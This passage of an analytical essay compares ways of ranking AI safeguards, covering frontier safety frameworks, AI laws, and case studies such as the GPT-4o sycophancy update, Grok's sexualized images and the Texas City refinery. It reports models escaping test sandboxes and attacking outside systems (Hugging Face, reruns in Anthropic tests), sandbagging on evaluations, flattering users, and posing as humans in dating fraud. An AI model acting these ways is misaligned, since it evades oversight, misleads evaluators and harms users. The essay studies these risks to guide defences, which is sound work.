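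The obvious remedy, ignoring probabilities below some threshold, makes the result depend on how finely a team divides the outcomes. Suppose a team ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100,000 and puts the yearly chance of a pandemic at 1 in 10,000. If it lists 20 equally likely pathogens separately, each has a probability of 1 in 200,000, so the team ignores the whole risk. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by discounting the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes instead of individual outcomes, but they think that version is still implausibly timid.

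Capping the loss works better in practice. If the team counts no disaster as worse than $10 trillion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster has an expected loss of at most $10 and becomes negligible in the ranking. The drawback is that a disaster that kills everyone then counts the same as one that kills far fewer. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has such a limit, since additional years of bad life do not seem to get less bad. A team can calculate the ranking both ways and treat any safeguard justified only by the uncapped figure as a philosophical commitment that the company's leaders should make openly.

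This problem hardly affects the pandemic in the example, because a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000 is far higher than one in a trillion. It comes to about 0.2% over a century, and ordinary people insure themselves against unlikely losses. The low probability is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the pandemic safeguard.

Exploitation-led ranking has the opposite fault. A team that funds only observed abuse gives the pandemic a probability of zero, which is the same mistake as multiplying by zero because investigators have not found a victim. By preferring the intrusion safeguard, the team also acts as if it knew that the probability was below 1 in 50,000. Sunstein accepts that choices reveal implied probabilities, but he says the same of his two Labradors when they decide whether a noise is dangerous, and this does not mean that the dogs know the odds. The implied probability is useful for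 showing the team what it would have to believe to justify its choice, but it is not evidence about the risk.

### Resilience or precaution

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against ranking safeguards by estimated catastrophic risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a trustworthy probability has to come from similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a reliable model, as with asteroid impacts. We have neither for human extinction from AI, so the published figures are guesses. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median among expert forecasters was 0.38%.

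They also show that a good track record would not reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to establish that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. In the worked example, an estimate of 1% when the truth was 1 in 100,000 would raise the pandemic safeguard's estimated benefit from $1.25 of harm averted per dollar to $1,250.

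This is a strong reason to distrust any single number and to prefer a threshold that people can debate, but a weaker reason for a company to stop estimating. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the use of forecasts to justify government policy that restricts people's freedom, and they write that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers". They are also discussing extinction, whereas an estimate for an engineered pandemic, though still very uncertain, involves some stages that researchers can test.

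In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead, meaning action now to limit the damage from whatever happens later. They favour measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. For biology, their 2026 essay recommends better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. They warn that restrictions on technology can backfire. The US government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it. After courts and officials rolled back the limits, encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

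Bernardi and colleagues suggest looking for such measures in three places: society can make harmful use harder, prevent the initial harm when it happens, or limit the damage afterwards. Against targeted phishing emails, for instance, a company can hide its staff's contact details, train them to recognise fakes, and plant misleading documents so that stolen files are less useful.

These measures belong in the same ranking as safeguards on the model. Suppose the $40 million would buy DNA screening that stops 20% of attackers whichever model they use. It would avert $0.50 to $50 of harm per dollar spent, which is less than a classifier that stops 50%, but slightly more than the same classifier once an unprotected rival has cut its benefit to a third. Screening would also catch attackers who had no AI help, a benefit the table leaves out. Investing in resilience still requires estimating unseen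 harms, because somebody has to decide how much to spend on screening before any attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little of this work, so a developer cannot leave out a safeguard by assuming that the screening exists.

The case for precaution is strongest when a loss is permanent. Sunstein's earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who know neither the size nor the likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A developer does something similar when it first offers a new model only on its own machines. It gives up some benefits of open release, but it can still add a safeguard if tests or early misuse reveal a danger, which it can no longer do once it publishes the model's weights.

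Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and research could settle the question. They count catastrophic failures of AI alignment as speculative, but not nuclear war. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very quickly, argues that this distinction is incoherent because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On one forecasting site, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more.

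Its main argument is that deep uncertainty is no reason to act as if safety were certain. In early March 2020, some commentators considered a global COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. By the time proof arrived, it was too late to prepare. The example is fair, but people who worried in March 2020 could point to a real virus and doubling case numbers, so it supports acting on early signs more clearly than acting with no signs. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a scare that came to nothing.

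Uncertainty also weakens the case against precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their 2024 essay asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. The reader accepts their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wants those policies to help if the risk is high as well. For a safeguards team, that favours first-layer checks that take little compute, accurate classifiers and better tests over blanket blocking or waiting.

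### Three questions for each failure mode

A team that cannot settle the probabilities can still work out what waiting would cost. For each failure mode, it can ask three questions:

1. Would anyone notice early abuse?
2. Could anyone undo the harm?
3. Could the team build a safeguard in time after the first case?

If all three answers are yes, the team can use observed abuse to rank the safeguards by harm averted per dollar. Waiting for abuse to appear will allow some preventable harm, but not much. Suppose a new kind of scam immediately reaches the level in the table, and the team needs two months to notice it and four to build a safeguard. The scams would cost $25 million in those six months, and the safeguard would have prevented a fifth of that, or $5 million.

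If a team wouldn't notice early abuse, it shouldn't delay acting just because no abuse has been recorded. It should fund detection first, and rank the risk using an estimated frequency until detection produces some results. If the team would notice early abuse but couldn't build a safeguard quickly enough, it should do the slow work in advance, such as collecting training data or hiring specialists, and postpone anything it can finish in a few weeks.

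If the harm is irreversible, the decision depends on how much damage the first successful case would do. If a catastrophe would take many attacks, as with chemical weapons, a developer with good detection and a nearly finished safeguard could still prevent most of the deaths. With a pandemic pathogen, the first case may cause the whole loss. The developer should then build the safeguard before it observes any abuse, provided that a credible threat model connects the AI model to the harm and the probability needed to justify the safeguard is plausible. It should start with the cheapest layer that works, and it can limit total spending by reserving a share of the budget for these safeguards.

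Intrusions fall in between. Victims and investigators notice many of them, and a developer can protect the next target, but nobody can get back 300,000 stolen identity records. If the team takes nine months to notice a new method and respond, intrusions at the level in the table cost $150 million in that time. The safeguard would have prevented $37.5 million of that, nearly twice its yearly cost. So the team should use observed abuse to choose which methods of attack to block, but keep investigators and detection tools ready before the next method appears.

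The answers can change even if the model's abilities stay the same. For example, early abuse becomes harder to notice if attackers move to a service that the developer doesn't monitor. If the model's weights are published, the answer to the third question becomes no for every failure mode, so the team should go through the whole list again before it agrees to an open release.

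## What company frameworks and laws put first

A safeguards team can rarely set its priorities freely, because its company has usually published a frontier safety framework, and laws in California and the European Union now bind large developers. Most of these frameworks and laws start from the worst harm a model could plausibly cause, but the people who enforce usage policies at the same companies mostly respond to abuse they have already found.

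### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability, which means measuring it for each major release and preparing safeguards in advance, if the risk passes five tests:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
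2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in severe harm.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

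Three areas pass: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

Helping a novice make a known pathogen passes all five tests. The path from advice to an epidemic is plausible, and developers can measure parts of it with planning tests and laboratory trials. An epidemic could kill millions. A novice with only the tools of 2021 would probably have failed, and nobody can take back a contagious virus once it is released.

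The dating apps on which Claude posed as human matches fail at least two of the tests. Americans reported losing $632 million to AI-related investment fraud in 2025. If only 4.8% of victims complain, the total would be about $13 billion, far below "hundreds of billions" even though it covers every AI tool the fraudsters used. The harm also builds up over weeks, and a developer that finds one network can protect the next victims. It is debatable whether the fraud is net new. Romance scams are old, but running 4,700 invented personas from one studio may not have been affordable in 2021.

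None of the five tests depends on whether anyone has ever caused the harm. The fourth, that the risk be net new, counts against harms with a long history because it rules out crimes that were just as easy in 2021. OpenAI treats experience with released models as important evidence about existing risks, but adds that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

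### Severe risks that nobody can measure yet

If a risk could be severe but does not meet all the criteria for tracking, OpenAI can put it on a second list, called Research Categories. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for these risks and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It promises to have safeguards ready before release only for tracked capabilities.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are on this second list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk. It also cites physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. Of the two, only the barriers are a good reason to rank the risk lower, because secrecy limits what OpenAI can find out but doesn't change how dangerous a model's help would be.

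The same list includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging could make a tracked capability look safely below its threshold. OpenAI proposes finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

Uncertainty therefore has opposite effects on the two lists. If OpenAI cannot measure a risk, the risk stays off the tracked list and gets weaker protection. For risks on that list, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when its tests could not rule out that they had. A team that follows the framework should check which risks are on the second list only because no test exists for them, and consider giving those risks an inexpensive safeguard in the meantime.

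OpenAI also took persuasion off its tracked list in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns it instead to rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but disagrees with taking it off the list. The earlier framework's highest level described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests, and thezvi doubts that society could cope with such a model. A company that waits for influence operations to become severe before tracking the capability would also lose the time to prepare that a preparedness framework is supposed to provide.

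### How the highest threshold worked in practice

OpenAI sets two levels for each capability it tracks. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

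On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra. Further tests confirmed that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

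The framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Continuing the rest fits the rule only if those requirements were the specification the framework calls for. The threshold clearly changed how OpenAI built and released the model, but it did not stop development for long.

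OpenAI was also responding to a real incident. During internal tests, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both this incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have done on the Astra results alone.

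OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its framework when it applied it to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described new rules for training as work in progress. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists no replacement among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November.

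### What Anthropic put in place of fixed commitments

Anthropic previously made a firmer promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy's first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level.

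Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds. It keeps the division made in version 3.0, released on 24 February, between what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its classifiers and other protections at least as strong as they are | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
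| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, including ones that steal the model |
| Sabotage important work that people trust it with | Publish its assessment of the models' behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that sabotage will not permanently raise the odds of a global catastrophe |
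| Automate research in key fields, starting with AI itself | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and pursue ambitious security projects | Protection against the strongest states and against the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

The fourth threshold is defined unusually precisely. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would make the yearly gain 81-fold (9 × 9), rather than 18-fold.

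Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's financial interest in continuing. Anthropic loosened a commitment because of a harm that, by its own account, has not yet occurred. Critics can fairly ask it for evidence as good as a developer would want before tightening one.

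Two new documents replace much of the old promise. The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. That standard is modest, though, because the UK AI Security Institute is much better than the bounty participants at finding new jailbreaks.

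The second is the Risk Report, which Anthropic published in February and August 2026. Each report considers the models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards together, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. The August report breaks its case on misaligned models into eight main claims, such as that expected harm from known misalignment is low, so a reader can dispute one claim and see what depends on it. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which has little independence because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Anthropic says that since version 3.2 of the policy, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request an outside review.

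Anthropic also considers observed events in its Risk Reports, though its policy otherwise starts from severity. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

Under version 3, Anthropic decides whether to stop mostly by judgment. An April update made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. A company can use this discretion well, but a safeguards team cannot plan around it as it could around a fixed rule.

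### Google DeepMind, and the abuse that frameworks leave out

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles OpenAI's. It sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, for weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research. It also has one for harmful manipulation, added five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Both companies started from severity but treated this risk differently because they disagreed about whether it was ready for a threshold.

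The frameworks otherwise have much in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several shared features, including conditions for halting development and a commitment to test models at their full ability. None of the thresholds described here depends on a count of past victims.

That count matters much more to the teams that enforce usage policies. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about customers who use Claude for hacking, yet the company banned 832 accounts for it in a year. Anthropic says its scaling policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, while its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with other concerns. OpenAI likewise says it has safeguards against many harms below its severity threshold. Its enforcement teams work from observed exploitation, starting with operations they have already found.

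This division makes sense because fraud investigators and biosecurity specialists need different evidence. But the two sides compete for the same engineers and computing power, and only work on worst-case risks has thresholds that can delay a release. As a launch date approaches, a team can therefore postpone the fraud detector but not the biology classifier. To avoid this, a company could give the fraud team its own budget, or make that team's work a condition of release once observed harm reaches a set level.

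### Legal duties before and after a harm

OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework on 28 May to show how its practices fit the new laws. The legal thresholds are much lower than its own. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is at least 200 times higher than California's for property damage.

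The table separates duties that apply because a model could do harm from duties that begin when an event occurs. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models presumed to pose systemic risk because their training took more than 10²⁵ calculations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Large developers of frontier models |
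| Because of possible harm | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model | Publish a safety framework |
| After an event | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Timing | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |

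The duties in the second row are based on worst-case severity, and they can override a company's own list of risks. The EU code names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore had to bring persuasion back into its governance framework a year after it stopped tracking that risk. It still has no finished risk levels for manipulation, and it relies mainly on monitoring for abuse after release, which it argues works better than testing beforehand.

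In California, what counts as reportable still depends mostly on severity, although the reporting duties look exploitation-led because they begin with something that has happened. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things: harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, tampering with or theft of a model's weights that injures or kills someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The dating apps would not qualify. Neither would the eleven months in which Anthropic's biology classifiers did not screen its contractors' traffic, because the definition does not cover a safeguard failure without a known victim.

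The EU duty covers less severe harm. Signatories to the code have two days to make a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A single death can therefore trigger a report, while California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 people harmed or a billion dollars lost.

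The reporting deadlines run from when a developer learns of an incident or establishes that it happened. A company that looks less hard will have less to report, so a law meant to improve the record can slightly reward poor detection. The EU code counters this with a request that signatories consider outside sources, including police and media reports and incident databases. The short deadlines give safeguards teams a reason to fund investigators early, because nobody can hire and train them within two days of a serious incident.

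### How much evidence should come before action

With each of these thresholds, lawmakers risk either acting too early or waiting too long, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma." Researchers disagree about how much proof lawmakers should require.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that very high standards of evidence favour delay, and that because some risks are harder to study than others, policymakers who demand proof will systematically neglect them. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s made the same demand, calling for more research while the harm continued. They conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to help people find and study the risks, and propose 15 goals for doing so.

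The tobacco comparison fits some AI harms better than others. Tobacco companies were still asking for proof after researchers had measured lung cancer in smokers. AI developers have similar evidence of fraud and hacking done with their own models, so a demand for more proof of those harms deserves suspicion. No such evidence exists yet for an AI-assisted epidemic, and a sceptic can ask for it in good faith. The argument against waiting for proof still applies, though, because the evidence might not exist until an epidemic has happened.

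Rishi Bommasani and colleagues are more conciliatory in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want policy to be guided by evidence and to help produce it. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith, and monitor harm after release. People who disagree about the size of the risk can support these measures, since the results could prove either side wrong.

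California's law is close to this approach. It mostly requires developers to publish and report, and leaves them to decide which safeguards to build. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also favours adopting safeguards that most people agree on now and strengthening the rules with experience. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, along with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The first three would produce evidence, but a speed limit would restrict developers before anyone had seen the harm, so it needs a stronger case.

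Acting early on a wrong guess can waste computing power and interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and it warns that the checks on Astra will sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Early rules can also commit regulators to the wrong measure of danger. The EU and California identify dangerous models partly by the computing power used in training, but OpenAI noted in April 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. A law that relies on training compute could therefore miss a dangerous model because it is small, while burdening larger models that are harmless.

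Acting late is also expensive and disruptive. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but its models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. The company then spent weeks securing its research systems, with what it calls "great cost and delays". The damage was limited enough for OpenAI to learn from the break-in, and it built a test that checks whether models attack the surrounding systems when a task is too hard. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

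The amount of evidence required should also depend on how easy a mistake is to undo. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks two months after launch. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new computing threshold each year, but only the legislature can adopt it. A company can therefore reasonably introduce a safeguard on weaker evidence than a lawmaker should need for a restriction, if the company measures the burden on users and is willing to loosen the safeguard.

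## Finding neglected risks and revising the ranking

A safeguards team looks hardest at the harms it already ranks high, so it rarely learns from its own data which harms it has ranked too low. It tends to discover these mistakes through users' complaints, a journalist's tests, an accident, or another company's disclosure. Teams that prioritize by severity are prone to overlook harms that are modest in each case but spread across many people, while teams that prioritize by observed exploitation can mistake a good record on small harms for protection against large ones.

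### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version praised users' bad ideas, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy".

OpenAI's published rules for its models already warned against sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. But according to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but results on the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who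 tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

A focus on severe misuse only partly explains the failure. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. User approval is a particularly bad test for this failure because people enjoy being agreed with. A team that set priorities by observed exploitation might have missed it too, since few users complain about flattery.

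OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and treating behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even if trial users approve of the model. Safeguards for users in mental distress took longer. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its protections could weaken over long conversations. It introduced parental controls the next month.

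In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, six months after withdrawing the flattering update.

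### Sexualized images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the requests, so its estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented people.

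xAI had plenty of warning. "Nudify" apps had been in the news for years, and in May 2025 the United States had made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In August, a journalist reported that Grok's video generator had produced nude footage of a celebrity without being asked for nudity. Outsiders know much less about xAI's testing than about OpenAI's, but the risk framework xAI published that August focused on catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons, and on loss of control.

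A company that followed either rule with any care could have caught this, although it looks like neglect caused by ranking risks by severity. The abuse was well documented, and a public image editor on a huge social network was bound to multiply it. Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, a policy that thezvi calls "rather bonkers crazy". The choice of rule hardly matters if nobody has the job of ranking risks.

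X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. This reduced the number of abusers but did not protect the people in the pictures. On 14 January, with regulators in several countries investigating or blocking Grok, X announced that it would stop all users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok still sometimes produced such images, even when they told it the person had not consented.

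### The refinery with an improving injury rate

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, its vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

BP had been tracking safety mainly through its rate of personal injuries. In 2007, a panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported that the company had taken improvement in this rate as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of a major accident. But a refinery's injury rate can fall steadily while its risk of an explosion rises, because the two have different causes. Gloves, handrails and careful driving prevent most everyday injuries, while preventing explosions depends on working alarms, maintenance and equipment that can release pressure safely.

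Many teams that rank by observed harm have the same kind of dashboard. A developer that halves its fraud complaints learns nothing from that about whether its biology classifier works. Anthropic's fraud results could have been excellent during the eleven months when its biology classifier did not screen its contractors' conversations.

BP could have found the danger at Texas City from its own history if it had counted releases and overfilled towers as well as injuries, though the case is often used to argue for imagining the worst. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents, and that most start-ups of the unit had involved high liquid levels in the tower. Neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner had investigated these events properly. The equivalent events for an AI developer are classifier outages, blocked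 attempts at serious misuse, and models reaching systems they should not have been able to reach.

The Baker panel told BP to track such precursors and to appoint an independent monitor who would report to the board for at least five years.

### Why people find near misses reassuring

Even a team that records near misses may draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but some participants read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had escaped failure only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed.

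In another exercise, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on, although the experimenters had given everyone the same probability of damage. Surviving a danger of unknown size is some evidence that the danger is small, but these participants knew the probability, so the rover's earlier survival should not have affected their decision.

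The description of a near miss affects how people respond. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer precautions against hurricanes if they thought of past storms as disasters that hadn't happened, and more if the description emphasized how close the damage had come. A team may therefore relax if it reads in a report that "no customer data was lost", but act if the same event is described as "the attacker had access to customer data for six hours".

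AI developers can replay some near misses, which refinery operators cannot do. In one of Anthropic's 2026 security tests, a research model broke into outsiders' systems and stopped once it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points within the same episode, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the first outcome may have been luck rather than a success of its training. If a model stops in 30% of reruns, a team should expect it to continue the attack in about seven of ten such situations, whatever happened the first time.

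### Measuring what a ranking leaves out

Three studies have compared what companies and researchers pay attention to with the harms on record. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards from the sharing platform Hugging Face, where developers use them to describe their models. They extracted 37,401 mentions of risks and compared these with 967 risks that researchers listed in the MIT Risk Repository and 869 real cases from the AI Incident Database.

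| Type of harm | Recorded incidents | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | under 1% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use. The evidence is much stronger for developers than for researchers. Malicious use's share of developers' attention was less than a fifth of its share of incidents, while its share of researchers' attention was only five percentage points below its share of incidents. Developers wrote mostly about bias (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%), which together do account for about half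 of the incidents.

Only 14% of the cards had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The developer percentages also include every copy of a card, so one widely reused text can represent thousands of models. A mismatch with the incident record doesn't prove a mistake. The researchers may be right to give socioeconomic harm 18% of their attention, because slow harms seldom make the news. The comparison is most useful for finding categories where a team should have to explain the gap.

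Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one, using the 24 risk types of the MIT repository. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and still did not in its next filing.

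Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved in the first incident but not the second.

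The likely explanation is that companies disclose harms that can cost them money. An injured customer can sue, but no particular person can sue over a weaker press. Fraud falls in between. Companies left out 42% of fraud incidents entirely, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss usually falls on the scam's victim and rarely reaches the platform.

The share of incidents missing from company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harm whole groups, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since, but for social system harms it barely changed, from 99% to 96%. Disclosure is a weak sign of action, because a company can warn investors about a risk without building a safeguard, or build one without mentioning it. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention what had happened. The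 study excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers that leading AI companies and universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Corporate papers increasingly concerned alignment and testing before release. Few dealt with what happens once people use a system in medicine or finance, or with persuasive and addictive features. Companies probably know more about deployed systems than these papers suggest, because published papers leave out internal work and the misuse reports that developers' investigators write. But outsiders cannot check knowledge that stays inside a company, so Strauss and colleagues want developers to give outside researchers access to data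 on how people use their models.

All three studies count categories, so a team can't use them to judge how much each neglected harm matters. They also mostly show neglect of harms that have already happened, and checking against an incident list won't reveal that a team has neglected the risk of a pandemic.

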